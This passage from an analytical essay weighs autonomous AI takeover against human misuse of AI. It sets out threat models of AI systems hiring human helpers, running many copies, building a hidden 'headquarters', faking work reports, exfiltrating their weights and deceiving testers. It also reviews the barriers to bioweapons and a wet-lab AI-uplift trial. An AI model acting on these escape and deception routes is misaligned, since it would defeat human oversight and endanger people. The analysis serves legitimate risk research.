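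An AI might not need the whole supply chain at the start. If everyone died, most other demand for electricity would disappear, and there would be millions of chips and solar panels to salvage. The AI would need only enough robots and supplies to last until it could build the rest. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an essay on an online forum, guesses that robots might take around a year to build a robot economy, with chip factories the main difficulty. That looks optimistic, since companies with experienced staff and willing suppliers usually take several years to build one chip factory. The essay also predicts that the robot economy would grow to about the size of the present world economy, which would be hard to hide if people were still alive.

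An AI that wants control can also leave people alive and let them keep working. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which two AI systems declare themselves the world's government. A minority of people accept them, including employees of a robotics company who know what the technology can do, and a major war follows. The survivors live pleasantly under AI control. The systems later secretly build enough robots to run the economy without people, and then exterminate the survivors.

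In this scenario, the AI systems take power well before they become self-sufficient. An AI would therefore need to be self-sufficient to wipe out humanity and survive, but not to gain lasting control. An AI that still depends on human workers has to keep them willing to work or frighten them into obedience, and a strike at a few power stations could threaten its rule.

### How fast it could happen

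A quick takeover would give people less time to respond, so the AI would need less ability to survive opposition. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Luuk, a machine-learning researcher at Pfizer, examines what a takeover lasting between a few minutes and a couple of weeks would require. Luuk distinguishes three things that people often confuse when discussing powerful AI. Intelligence is how well a system picks out ideas that turn out to be correct, given the same information and computing power as its rivals. Knowledge is the information the system already has or can look up without experimenting or breaking into anything. Control is the set of actions the system can carry out with its tools, permissions and physical access.

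On Luuk's account, a fast takeover would follow if all of these conditions held:

1. A superintelligent AI exists.
2. It either has the knowledge it needs or lacks some of it.
3. If it lacks some, it gets the missing knowledge quickly.
4. It quickly turns that knowledge into control of something that could cause a catastrophe.
5. The knowledge and control together are enough to cause one.
6. It promptly uses them to do so.

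Luuk doubts the third condition most. If the plan depends on a new physical technology, the AI has to test its ideas physically, which takes time. A drug company needs days or weeks to make a new molecule, weeks or months to test whether it is toxic, and years for clinical trials. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. A more intelligent system would choose better experiments, but it couldn't make cells grow faster.

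Luuk expresses this in a simple model. An agent chooses a productive idea with probability β, which represents its intelligence. Otherwise it chooses at random, and a share *r* of all the available ideas are productive. Its overall chance of choosing a productive idea is

*p* = β + (1 − β)*r*

Suppose a superintelligent agent has β = 0.9 and an ordinary one has β = 0.1. If half of all ideas are productive, their chances of picking a productive one are 0.95 and 0.55, so the superintelligent agent is only 1.7 times as fast. If one idea in ten is productive, it is 4.8 times as fast. However rare productive ideas become, it can't be more than nine times as fast (0.9 ÷ 0.1).

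Luuk also simulated a search in which physical tests took 100 times as long as digital ones. An agent that always chose the best available idea needed about 902 units of time with physical tests and 9.4 with digital ones.

These results follow largely from the assumptions. Every test in the simulation takes a fixed time, and the agent runs one test at a time, whereas an automated laboratory can run thousands at once. Luuk accepts that parallel tests help, but notes that many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. The simulation illustrates well why intelligence alone can't remove the delay, but we can't use it to estimate whether the delay would be three weeks or ten years.

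Luuk makes an exception for takeovers that happen entirely on computers. An AI can test software in seconds and run many tests at once. It could also move money or reconfigure cloud computers with stolen passwords before anyone noticed. An AI might not need new knowledge if a dangerous system already exists and is protected only by a weak authorisation procedure.

Luuk argues that people can slow the AI down here by requiring physical keys or approval from several people for the most important actions. When the digital simulation included ten steps with slow approvals, the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The superintelligent agent wasted little time elsewhere, so waiting for approval took up a larger share of its total time.

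Experiments would also delay a terrorist who wants an untested weapon, with or without an AI adviser. Misuse has the advantage when the attacker needs only an explanation of established knowledge, while an AI attempting a takeover would have to invent something. The AI could still succeed despite the delay. Luuk presents the six conditions as sufficient for a fast takeover, and allows for slower ones. But an AI that needed five years of experiments would have to hide its purpose for that long.

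### Borrowed people and many copies

An AI attempting a takeover appears to need far more capabilities than a human attacker does, but it might hire people to do what it can't, as a company director hires someone to repair a boiler. If it can obtain human help cheaply enough, much of the difference between what takeover and misuse require disappears.

Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* gives a detailed version of this objection that doesn't rely on superintelligence. He imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely could do, and assumes it arrives around 2036. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it, so the computers used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.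 The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could research how to use them more efficiently.

To avoid a shutdown, the copies would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they could operate servers and factories safely. They might recruit human allies with lies, threats or sincere promises to treat them well later, and the allies could buy the property in their own names. Or the copies might stay on a company's servers and fake evidence that they were doing their assigned work. Once a headquarters had enough weapons and allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

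*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that an AI that still depended on human labour could pay people or companies for particular tasks, and notes that the leader of an organisation could already do all their work remotely. *Superintelligence Strategy* points to North Korea, which has made billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, as a model for how an AI could get the money.

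Human help would also make it easier for an AI to spread. RepliBench, a set of tests created by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides autonomous replication into obtaining resources, getting the model's parameters out, installing them on other computers, and staying there for a long time. An employee with the right access could copy the parameters onto a drive. Someone with a passport and a bank account could rent the computers, which would get the AI past the identity checks that Bengio and colleagues name as an obstacle. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that one person deliberately releasing a capable AI without safeguards could be enough to start a loss of control.

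### How much human help is worth

There are good reasons to doubt that an AI could recruit as many people as it would need. Political and military leaders have usually won followers through personal presence and a record of visible success. An AI that communicates by text and video would lack personal presence, and at the start it would have no record of success either. It could use a human frontman, but then its followers might be loyal to him rather than to the AI. An AI that relied on payments would be vulnerable if governments froze its accounts, and one that held territory would be vulnerable to a blockade.

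The AI would also have difficulty building weapons, which requires specialised factories, materials, repeated testing and workers with practical experience. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from early design to production at scale, even with government funding and the cooperation of large companies. People following instructions from an employer they had never met would probably take longer.

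These doubts are strongest when a few AI systems start with nothing and have to act in secret. They matter less in Karnofsky's main scenario, where companies and governments have already put AI systems in charge of important decisions, and perhaps of vehicles and military drones. Such systems could misdirect the equipment they had been given, without needing to inspire devotion in strangers or design a new fighter. Many of the helpers wouldn't need to be loyal either, since a courier will deliver a package for anyone who pays.

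However, Karnofsky assumes a great deal by starting from AI systems that have already coordinated to overthrow humanity. He sets aside whether they would want to. Copies of one model might share an aim, but models from competing companies might not, because they were trained differently. If some of them stayed loyal to people, they could help find and stop the others.

An AI with human help doesn't need robots or property in its own name, and it doesn't need to be self-sufficient as long as people keep working. But it must judge whom to approach, persuade or pay them, check that they did the work, and stop them from reporting it. Four of the seven capabilities that Bengio and colleagues list (deception, theory of mind, oversight evasion and persuasion) largely concern dealing with people. An AI that commanded a large robot army would need these four much less.

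The plan becomes harder to keep secret as the number of helpers grows. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 1 percent chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. With 100 people, the chance that the plan stays secret for the year is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. With 1,000 people, it is about 0.004 percent.

An AI could reduce this risk by giving each worker a task too small to reveal the purpose, as intelligence agencies do. But it would then have to divide up the work, write instructions that make sense without context, and correct mistakes by people who don't know what they are helping to build.

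An AI that used copies of itself instead of people would avoid the risk of a recruit changing sides. But investigators who caught one copy could study the model that all the copies share, and might learn how the others would behave or how to detect them.

Human help therefore lowers the physical demands of a takeover much more than it lowers the demands on the AI's planning and social skills.

### When a person wants to rule

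The fair comparison for an AI that seeks lasting control is a person who also seeks it, such as a president who uses AI to stay in office permanently.

The president already has most of what a rogue AI would have to obtain. The army and police take orders from the president's office. The state has money, buildings, secure networks and files on possible opponents, and investigators who noticed something odd might have to report it to the conspirators. Power stations would probably keep running, because most of their staff would go to work the next morning. Luuk observes that leaders of ordinary ability have caused enormous harm after inheriting an autocratic state, because they controlled its institutions. In Luuk's terms, such a leader starts with a lot of control and so needs much less intelligence and knowledge.

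A ruler's control consists mostly of other people obeying, and they can refuse. The plotters who tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991 included the Soviet Union's vice-president, prime minister, defence minister and head of the KGB. Their coup collapsed within three days, after members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

AI could help future plotters by replacing people who refuse to take part. Suppose a coup needs the work of 10,000 people, including soldiers, police officers, analysts, technicians and clerks. AI has to do the work of 1,000 people if the other 9,000 would cooperate, but the work of 8,000 if only 2,000 would. A very popular president might not need AI at all, while a hated one might need AI systems that could do almost every job in a security service. Doing the physical jobs would require large numbers of armed robots or drones.

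The AI systems would have to do far more for a small group of conspirators than an AI adviser would have to do for a terrorist. They would have to work reliably in many different roles, often with little supervision, because the group couldn't closely direct thousands of them. They would also have to obey illegal orders that human officials had refused.

The leader of an AI company would start with different advantages. They might have the world's most capable model, the power to decide how to train it, computers, money and a legal identity. But a company has no army and no authority over the public, so its leader would have to rely on AI to hack, persuade, make weapons or gain influence inside the government. The AI would not need a harmful aim of its own, but it might need nearly all the other capabilities a rogue AI would need.

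Some plans for human-directed misuse would require the capabilities that a user normally makes unnecessary. If company insiders secretly trained a model to obey them and then sold it to the army, the model would have to conceal its loyalty from the army's testers, possibly for years. It would need to deceive people, recognise tests and evade monitoring, as a misaligned AI would, and none of this would be easier because a human chose the goal.

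Misusing AI to secure lasting control can require nearly as much of the AI as an autonomous takeover would, if the person misusing it has few supporters. A popular ruler with a loyal army would need almost nothing from it.

A human-directed takeover could also make an autonomous one easier. Conspirators who replace soldiers and officials with AI, because people might disobey, also remove the people who could have stopped the AI. They would then have to trust the systems they had put in charge of weapons, communications and surveillance. If those systems had a harmful aim of their own, they would no longer need to recruit allies or build a headquarters, because the conspirators would already have given them the means to take control.

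## The record before AI and what held attackers back

The argument that misuse will come first assumes a person who has a motive, money and time, and lacks only expert knowledge. Such people existed long before AI models. If knowledge was all they lacked, attackers who had it should have succeeded, and the lack of it should explain why the others failed.

The table lists the parts that each of four efforts needed. The column on the anthrax letters assumes that the FBI identified the right man. The last column describes an exercise in which nobody intended harm.

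| Part | Aum Shinrikyo, biological | Aum Shinrikyo, sarin | Anthrax letters, 2001 | Nth Country Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Present | Present | Present, perhaps not for mass death | None |
| Money | Ample | Ample | Little needed | Assumed |
| Knowledge | Partial, in the wrong speciality | Sufficient | Present | Sufficient for a design |
| Skilled hands | Missing | Sufficient | Present | Untested |
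| Materials | Probably failed | On open sale | At the workplace | Assumed |
| Organisation | Poor | Poor | One person | Three people and a helpful laboratory |
| Delivery | Failed | Crude but deadly | The post | Untested |

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult that grew out of a yoga studio in Tokyo. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached a coming apocalypse. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Asahara then decided to hasten the apocalypse.

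Much of what outsiders know about the cult's weapons work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the project behind it for the Center for a New American Security. His team interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Philipp Bleek, a nonproliferation scholar who worked on the project's early stages, reviews its findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

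By 1995, the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and roughly two dozen properties. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites an estimate that the cult spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. That is more than a thousand times the $50,000 that Karnofsky allowed his hypothetical novice with an AI adviser, although the $60 million also covered chemical weapons.

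The biological programme produced nothing that worked. The cult seriously pursued two agents, botulinum toxin and anthrax, and Bleek thinks it probably never had a harmful strain of either. It still made hundreds of tonnes of liquid. Mice exposed to the supposed toxin stayed healthy, and so did a member who slipped into a tank of it and nearly drowned. In 1990 the cult sprayed the liquid from trucks near the Japanese parliament, two US naval bases and an airport, but nobody fell ill and the police didn't notice.

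Bleek argues that the cult would have failed even with a harmful strain. It would have struggled to grow enough of it, its members would almost certainly have infected themselves, and its spraying equipment would have reached few other people. One member recalled that a pump "spouted like a whale", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

Some of the cult's problems came from ignorance. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had trained in veterinary medicine and studied viruses as a doctoral student, but both of the cult's biological projects depended on bacteria. Other problems had little to do with science. Several leaders exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. The cult didn't order microbes from legitimate collections because it feared leaving a trail. When police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, the cult expected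 a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, though the police didn't know what it was building.

The same cult succeeded with sarin, a nerve agent. Its attacks in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about 20 people and made thousands ill. The comparison is especially useful because the leader, the money and the bad management were the same in both programmes. Danzig's explanation was that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas with chemicals "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe".

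Poor organisation can't explain the biological failure by itself, since it didn't prevent the sarin attacks. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of practical skill from other factors either, because for sarin the cult could buy what it needed on the open market and had people with suitable training.

### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators. The spores killed five people and infected 17 others. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), investigators concluded that the sender had highly sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to produce and handle very pure spores.

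The FBI attributed the letters to Bruce Ivins, an army microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines. He died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific panel later concluded that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from.

If the FBI was right, Ivins, working alone, did what a wealthy cult could not. He had expertise, but his job also gave him the organism, years of practice with it, a suitable laboratory and an innocent reason to be there at night. His case therefore doesn't show that expertise alone is decisive. An AI adviser could give an outsider some of his expertise, but not these other advantages.

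The letters are also weak evidence about mass killing. The first batch included advice to take penicillin, which suggests the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible.

### A bomb on paper

The Nth Country Experiment tested what people could do with published knowledge alone. In the early 1960s, American officials worried about which country would get nuclear weapons next. In 1964, the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. A third physicist joined in 1965, and one of the original pair left in 1966 (National Security Archive, 2025).

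The physicists had to produce a "credible" design with a militarily significant yield. They could use the laboratory's computers, but had to communicate with the committee overseeing them in writing, because the managers feared that an expert's reaction might give them a hint. They chose the harder of the two known types of bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem. The work took three years instead of the one the laboratory had expected, and ended in 1967 with a hypothetical test.

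The evidence that the bomb would have worked is weaker than popular accounts suggest. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, points to surviving passages of a critique in which the laboratory disputed some of the physicists' figures and said that confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Censors had removed the critique's conclusions. Wellerstein found no evidence in the report that anyone but the physicists expected the design to perform as planned, though one of the physicists recalled a senior colleague saying that it would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

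The documents the Archive collected are some evidence against his doubts. A State Department notice described the design as workable, and the colleague, James Frank, told officials in briefings that the experiment had succeeded. Neither document gives a yield, and Frank was presenting his own laboratory's project.

If Frank was right, a few clever people with a good library could get most of the way to a design. He didn't think just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

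The exercise covered only the design. The physicists never had to make the nuclear material, shape the parts or assemble them safely. An appendix to the report put the cost of a reactor and processing plants at about $60 million, or roughly $600 million today, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. Missing knowledge was therefore probably not the main barrier to nuclear weapons even in 1967, and an AI adviser would do little for a terrorist who had no source of plutonium or enriched uranium. AI advice is more worrying for biological weapons because their materials are easier to get, so more depends on the attacker's knowledge and skill.

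### When every step has to work

In *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020), an attack is a chain of *N* steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and it succeeds only if every step does. An actor's chance at each step depends on their "power", which includes such things as skill and resources. The chance follows an S-shaped curve, close to zero for weak actors and close to one for strong ones. If an actor with power *p* passes each step with probability *s*(*p*), and the steps are independent, the chance of completing the chain is

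*P* = *s*(*p*)*ᴺ*

Power is distributed according to a power law, so there are many weak actors and very few strong ones. Each weak actor has a poor chance of success, but there may be enough of them to make up for it.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak actors, who pass each step with probability 0.3, and 10 strong ones, who pass each with probability 0.9. If all of them try, the expected numbers of successful attacks are:

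| Steps in the chain | From 10,000 weak actors | From 10 strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 24 | 5.9 |

When an attack takes ten steps, nearly all the danger comes from the ten strong actors, but when it takes five, four-fifths of the danger comes from the weak ones. Sandberg and Nelson similarly conclude that a powerful actor is the most likely perpetrator of a biological attack, but that weaker actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the number of steps falls. Montague (2023) summarises their paper as arguing that amateurs as a group pose most of the danger, but this is true only when an attack takes few steps.

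Suppose an AI adviser raises the weak actors' chance of success from 0.3 to 0.9 at one step of the ten-step chain. Their expected successes triple to 0.18, and the strong actors still account for most of the total. If the advice helps as much at five of the ten steps, the weak actors' expected successes rise to about 14. Knowledge may be a single item on a list of what an attacker needs, but it is needed at many steps. Aum Shinrikyo lacked it when it chose its organisms, tried to grow them and built its sprayers. An attacker who lacks knowledge can therefore gain more from advice than its single place on the list suggests.

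If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one largely determines who succeeds. Suppose a weak actor has a 0.9 chance of completing each of nine steps and a 0.001 chance of completing the tenth. Advice that made the first nine certain would multiply the overall chance of success by only 2.6, while advice that raised the tenth to 0.9 would multiply it by 900. The effect of advice therefore depends largely on whether such a step exists and whether advice can help with it.

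Specialists disagree about how many people could misuse viral genomes and what holds them back. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera reports two experts' estimates of how many people in American universities have the skill and access to do it. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000, and the other 40 to 70. They differed mainly over how difficult one laboratory step is and whether colleagues would notice someone working at night. The experts Righetti interviewed mostly rejected the idea of a single decisive step. They instead compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, and said that removing several does much more damage than removing one.

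The model treats each attack as a single pass through the chain, which doesn't fit Aum Shinrikyo. An actor who has a 30 percent chance of completing a step and can try it four times has a 76 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Fox News' *Study* quotes the CNAS report's warning that terrorists will use time for "trial and error", which is how the cult arrived at sarin. Each further try also gives the police another opportunity to catch the attacker. An adviser who cut the number of attempts would therefore save the attacker time and reduce the risk of being caught.

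### Would advice have been enough?

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, is a leading advocate of the view that it would not. According to Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she has long argued that organisational problems and a lack of tacit knowledge held back both states and terrorists. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that is hard to put into words, and people usually pick it up by working beside someone who has it. In a large project, no single person has all of it. Secrecy makes this worse because people who can't talk freely can't learn from one another's mistakes. Fear of punishment also leads people to report results they haven't achieved.

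States also had trouble developing biological weapons. By her estimates, which Righetti cites, the Soviet Union spent $35 billion on them, the United States $700 million, Iraq $80 million and South Africa $30 million, and she argues that none got results that justified the spending. These programmes could hire experts, so a shortage of advice can't have been their main difficulty. But the Soviet Union did load several agents into munitions, and the superpowers wanted weapons that would store well and perform predictably in war, while a terrorist might settle for something much cruder.

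In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy compares laboratory work to a trade that individuals have had to learn through something like an apprenticeship. He says that having a recipe doesn't mean you can bake a soufflé. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* includes muscle memory and sense memory among the things a beginner lacks.

People who worry about AI advisers can accept much of this history and draw the opposite lesson. Endo was a virologist struggling with bacteria, and he lacked a patient, discreet expert who was always available. Some tacit knowledge is missing from published papers only because nobody bothered to write it down, and an expert could pass it on in conversation. The rest is manual skill, which conversation can't convey. Historical accounts seldom separate the two, so they can't show how much of the barrier an adviser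 would remove.

AI could also reduce the organisational problem. Aum Shinrikyo needed different specialists, who had to cooperate in secret under a leader they were afraid to disappoint. One person with an AI that knows several specialities has no colleagues to mislead or be betrayed by. That person would have to do all the laboratory work alone, but the anthrax letters suggest that this needn't prevent a small plot.

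Still, the cult's worst decisions weren't obviously due to a lack of advice. Its own test on mice had shown that the liquid was harmless, and the cult sprayed it anyway. An adviser could have explained what the result meant, but Asahara's followers might not have told him. Advice also wouldn't have removed the fear of detection, which limited where the cult could get its materials. The record best supports the view that an adviser would have removed several of the barriers but not all of them, so knowledge probably wasn't the only thing the cult lacked.

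Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about secrecy would also apply to an AI that split weapons work among human recruits to hide a planned takeover, because the isolated workers couldn't learn from one another.

### How much a few cases can show

Bleek counts two known attempts by anyone other than a state to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon: Aum Shinrikyo's, which failed completely, and the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Even if groups like Aum Shinrikyo succeeded half the time, a single failure would be unsurprising. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) notes that parts of the cult's activities remain poorly understood and that no comprehensive account exists.

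The absence of a mass-casualty biological attack since then is a little more informative. After the Tokyo attack, several prominent Americans predicted a mass-casualty attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). Olvera counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters. If the chance of a biological attack with mass deaths had been 20 percent a year, the probability of 30 years without one would have been about 0.1 percent, so the more alarming forecasts look wrong. But a chance of 2 percent a year, which is still a grave risk, would have made 30 years without such an attack more likely than not.

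The practitioners Olvera interviewed think biological weapons are rare partly because they are bad weapons. They are hard to aim, as Amodei also mentions, and hard to time, and a bomb or a gun is cheaper, faster and more predictable. If that is the main reason, better advice on biology would change little. AI also makes the alternatives easier, so it may not change which weapon an attacker prefers. If people have instead avoided biological weapons mainly because they expect to fail, an AI adviser could lead many who have never tried to do so, and we can't infer from their past inaction how they would behave.

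There may also have been more attempts than were recorded. In 1993, neighbours complained about a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling near one of the cult's buildings. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. If the cult had given up before turning to sarin, outsiders might never have learned that it had tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo.

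## Experiments on how far AI helps people do laboratory biology

Experiments can come closer than the historical record to showing how many failed attackers would have succeeded with better advice. Researchers can give two groups of people the same goal, laboratory, materials and time, and let only one group use AI. The participants supply the effort and do the physical work, while the AI supplies knowledge. The group with AI should do much better if beginners are held back by a lack of knowledge, but about as well as the other group if they are held back by a lack of laboratory skill.

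Karnofsky proposed a similar experiment in which a human expert would give the advice. If an AI model gives the advice and the experiment shows little benefit, the result is harder to interpret, because advice may not help much or that model's advice may have been poor. Researchers still disagree about which explains the result of the largest trial so far.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran this trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots). They recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so they knew more science than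 most people. Earlier published studies of hands-on work were short or included at most ten people.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block answers on dangerous subjects. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI and then had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which those companies belong, helped pay for the trial but had no authority over its design. The researchers registered their main measure before the work began.

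The participants attempted five harmless tasks that together resemble the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was a warm-up in measuring tiny amounts of liquid. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive through several generations, join pieces of DNA correctly, and get cells to produce a virus that doesn't cause disease and can't multiply on its own. The last was to measure the amount of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, in a sample.

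The organisers set goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to work out which methods and materials to use. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The table gives the share of each group that succeeded, using figures from the paper and from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a shorter account of the trial.

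| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Joining DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

The main measure was success at all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group managed it, and five in the internet group.

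The P value for this result was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about 76 percent of the time. Researchers usually want a P value below 0.05 to call a difference statistically significant. However, a small trial can easily miss a real effect, so a high P value doesn't show that AI is useless.

The success rate in the AI group was 0.79 times the rate in the internet group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to about 2.6 times as likely.

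The interval is this wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had little power to detect a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success (the number of people who succeed for each one who fails), the completion rate would have risen from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, and the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the difference. It had a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17 percent.

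Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) had forecast that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would succeed. They badly overestimated beginners' success in both groups, but may have been closer on how much AI helps. They expected it to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the interval.

AI seems to have helped most with keeping cells alive. The AI group's success rate was 13.5 percentage points higher, and its members succeeded about six days earlier on average and in fewer attempts. The P value for the difference in success rates was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7 percent succeeded with AI and 62.5 percent without it, and the P value fell to 0.025. But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks without adjusting for the number of tests.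 If AI had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant would still be about 19 percent.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in the tasks' difficulty and the participants' skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This means that, if the model is right, there is a 95 percent probability that the true value lies in that range. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was 85.5 percent. If 10 percent of beginners can complete a task with the internet, the estimate implies that about 14 percent would complete it with AI, though the figure could plausibly be as low as 7 or as high as 26. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after they saw how few people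 had succeeded, so it deserves less trust than one they had planned.

The researchers also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a few people who start well can give their group a lead at every later step. Most likely, the models of mid-2025 helped beginners to get started and to get further, but didn't help many more of them to finish.

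Members of the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think the models had helped less, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

### What the participants didn't have to do

Active Site supplied much of what an attacker would have to find. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, materials, hourly pay and a safe place to work. They didn't have to hide what they were doing or persuade a supplier to sell them anything. Hong and colleagues also simplified some of the work and kept the tasks separate, so a participant who failed to join the DNA correctly could still attempt the virus task with DNA the organisers provided.

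The share of beginners who could make a dangerous virus in the same eight weeks would almost certainly be lower than the trial's completion rates of 5 to 7 percent. Active Site notes that even influenza is generally harder to produce than the harmless virus in the trial. Participants also did not have to obtain a pathogen, which Aum Shinrikyo had to do.

In other ways the participants had a harder time than a determined plotter would. The rules stopped them from studying at home or asking anyone for help, and they had to finish within 156 hours, whereas a plotter could spend a year on the work.

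These conditions affect the comparison between the groups less, because both groups worked under them. A trial that provides the laboratory tests whether AI can supply one missing part when nearly all the others are already there, which is the situation the argument about misuse describes. It can't measure how well AI helps someone set up a laboratory.

### Poor advice or unskilled hands

Many people took the trial as evidence that hands-on skill is the real barrier. In the DNA task, the one where the AI group did slightly worse, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable method of joining them before doing any laboratory work. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, but only 12 succeeded. If the other 44 had the right materials and still failed, they presumably lacked skill.

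In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) challenge this reading. With others at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a policy research institute, they reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the AI models. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA that happened to include the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. The table groups all 77 people in the AI group by the outcome of their last attempt.

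| Outcome on the DNA task | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used a workable approach and failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people tried an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded. Under the original count, the success rate would have been 21 percent. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had chosen an approach that could not have worked, however skilled they were.

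Choosing the pieces required no manual skill. A participant could do it at a computer by comparing sequences of letters, and an AI adviser should be most useful for this kind of problem. Hong and colleagues had noticed that the models often gave wrong answers on this task. Rodriguez and colleagues show how much of the failure such mistakes could explain.

The 41 percent may overestimate how well beginners in general would do with good advice. People who spotted the right approach despite poor advice were probably more able or more careful than the rest, and some of those who chose wrongly would have failed at the bench anyway. If the 41 percent did apply to all 60, about 25 of them would have succeeded using a workable approach. That would be 32 percent of the AI group, compared with the 18 percent of the internet group who succeeded.

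Even perfect advice on the DNA task could have raised the AI group's completion rate for the core tasks from 5.2 percent to at most 18 percent, because those tasks also included producing the virus, which only 18 percent of the group managed. For a higher rate, the AI would also have had to give better help with the virus task, where more of the work is physical.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that AI models from 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes and cope much better with badly written questions. They expect future trials to find larger effects. This prediction is reasonable, but they measured only the quality of the models' advice. No published wet-lab trial appears to have tested whether beginners succeed more often with a 2026 model. The September review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still relies on the Active Site trial for its account of laboratory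 tasks.

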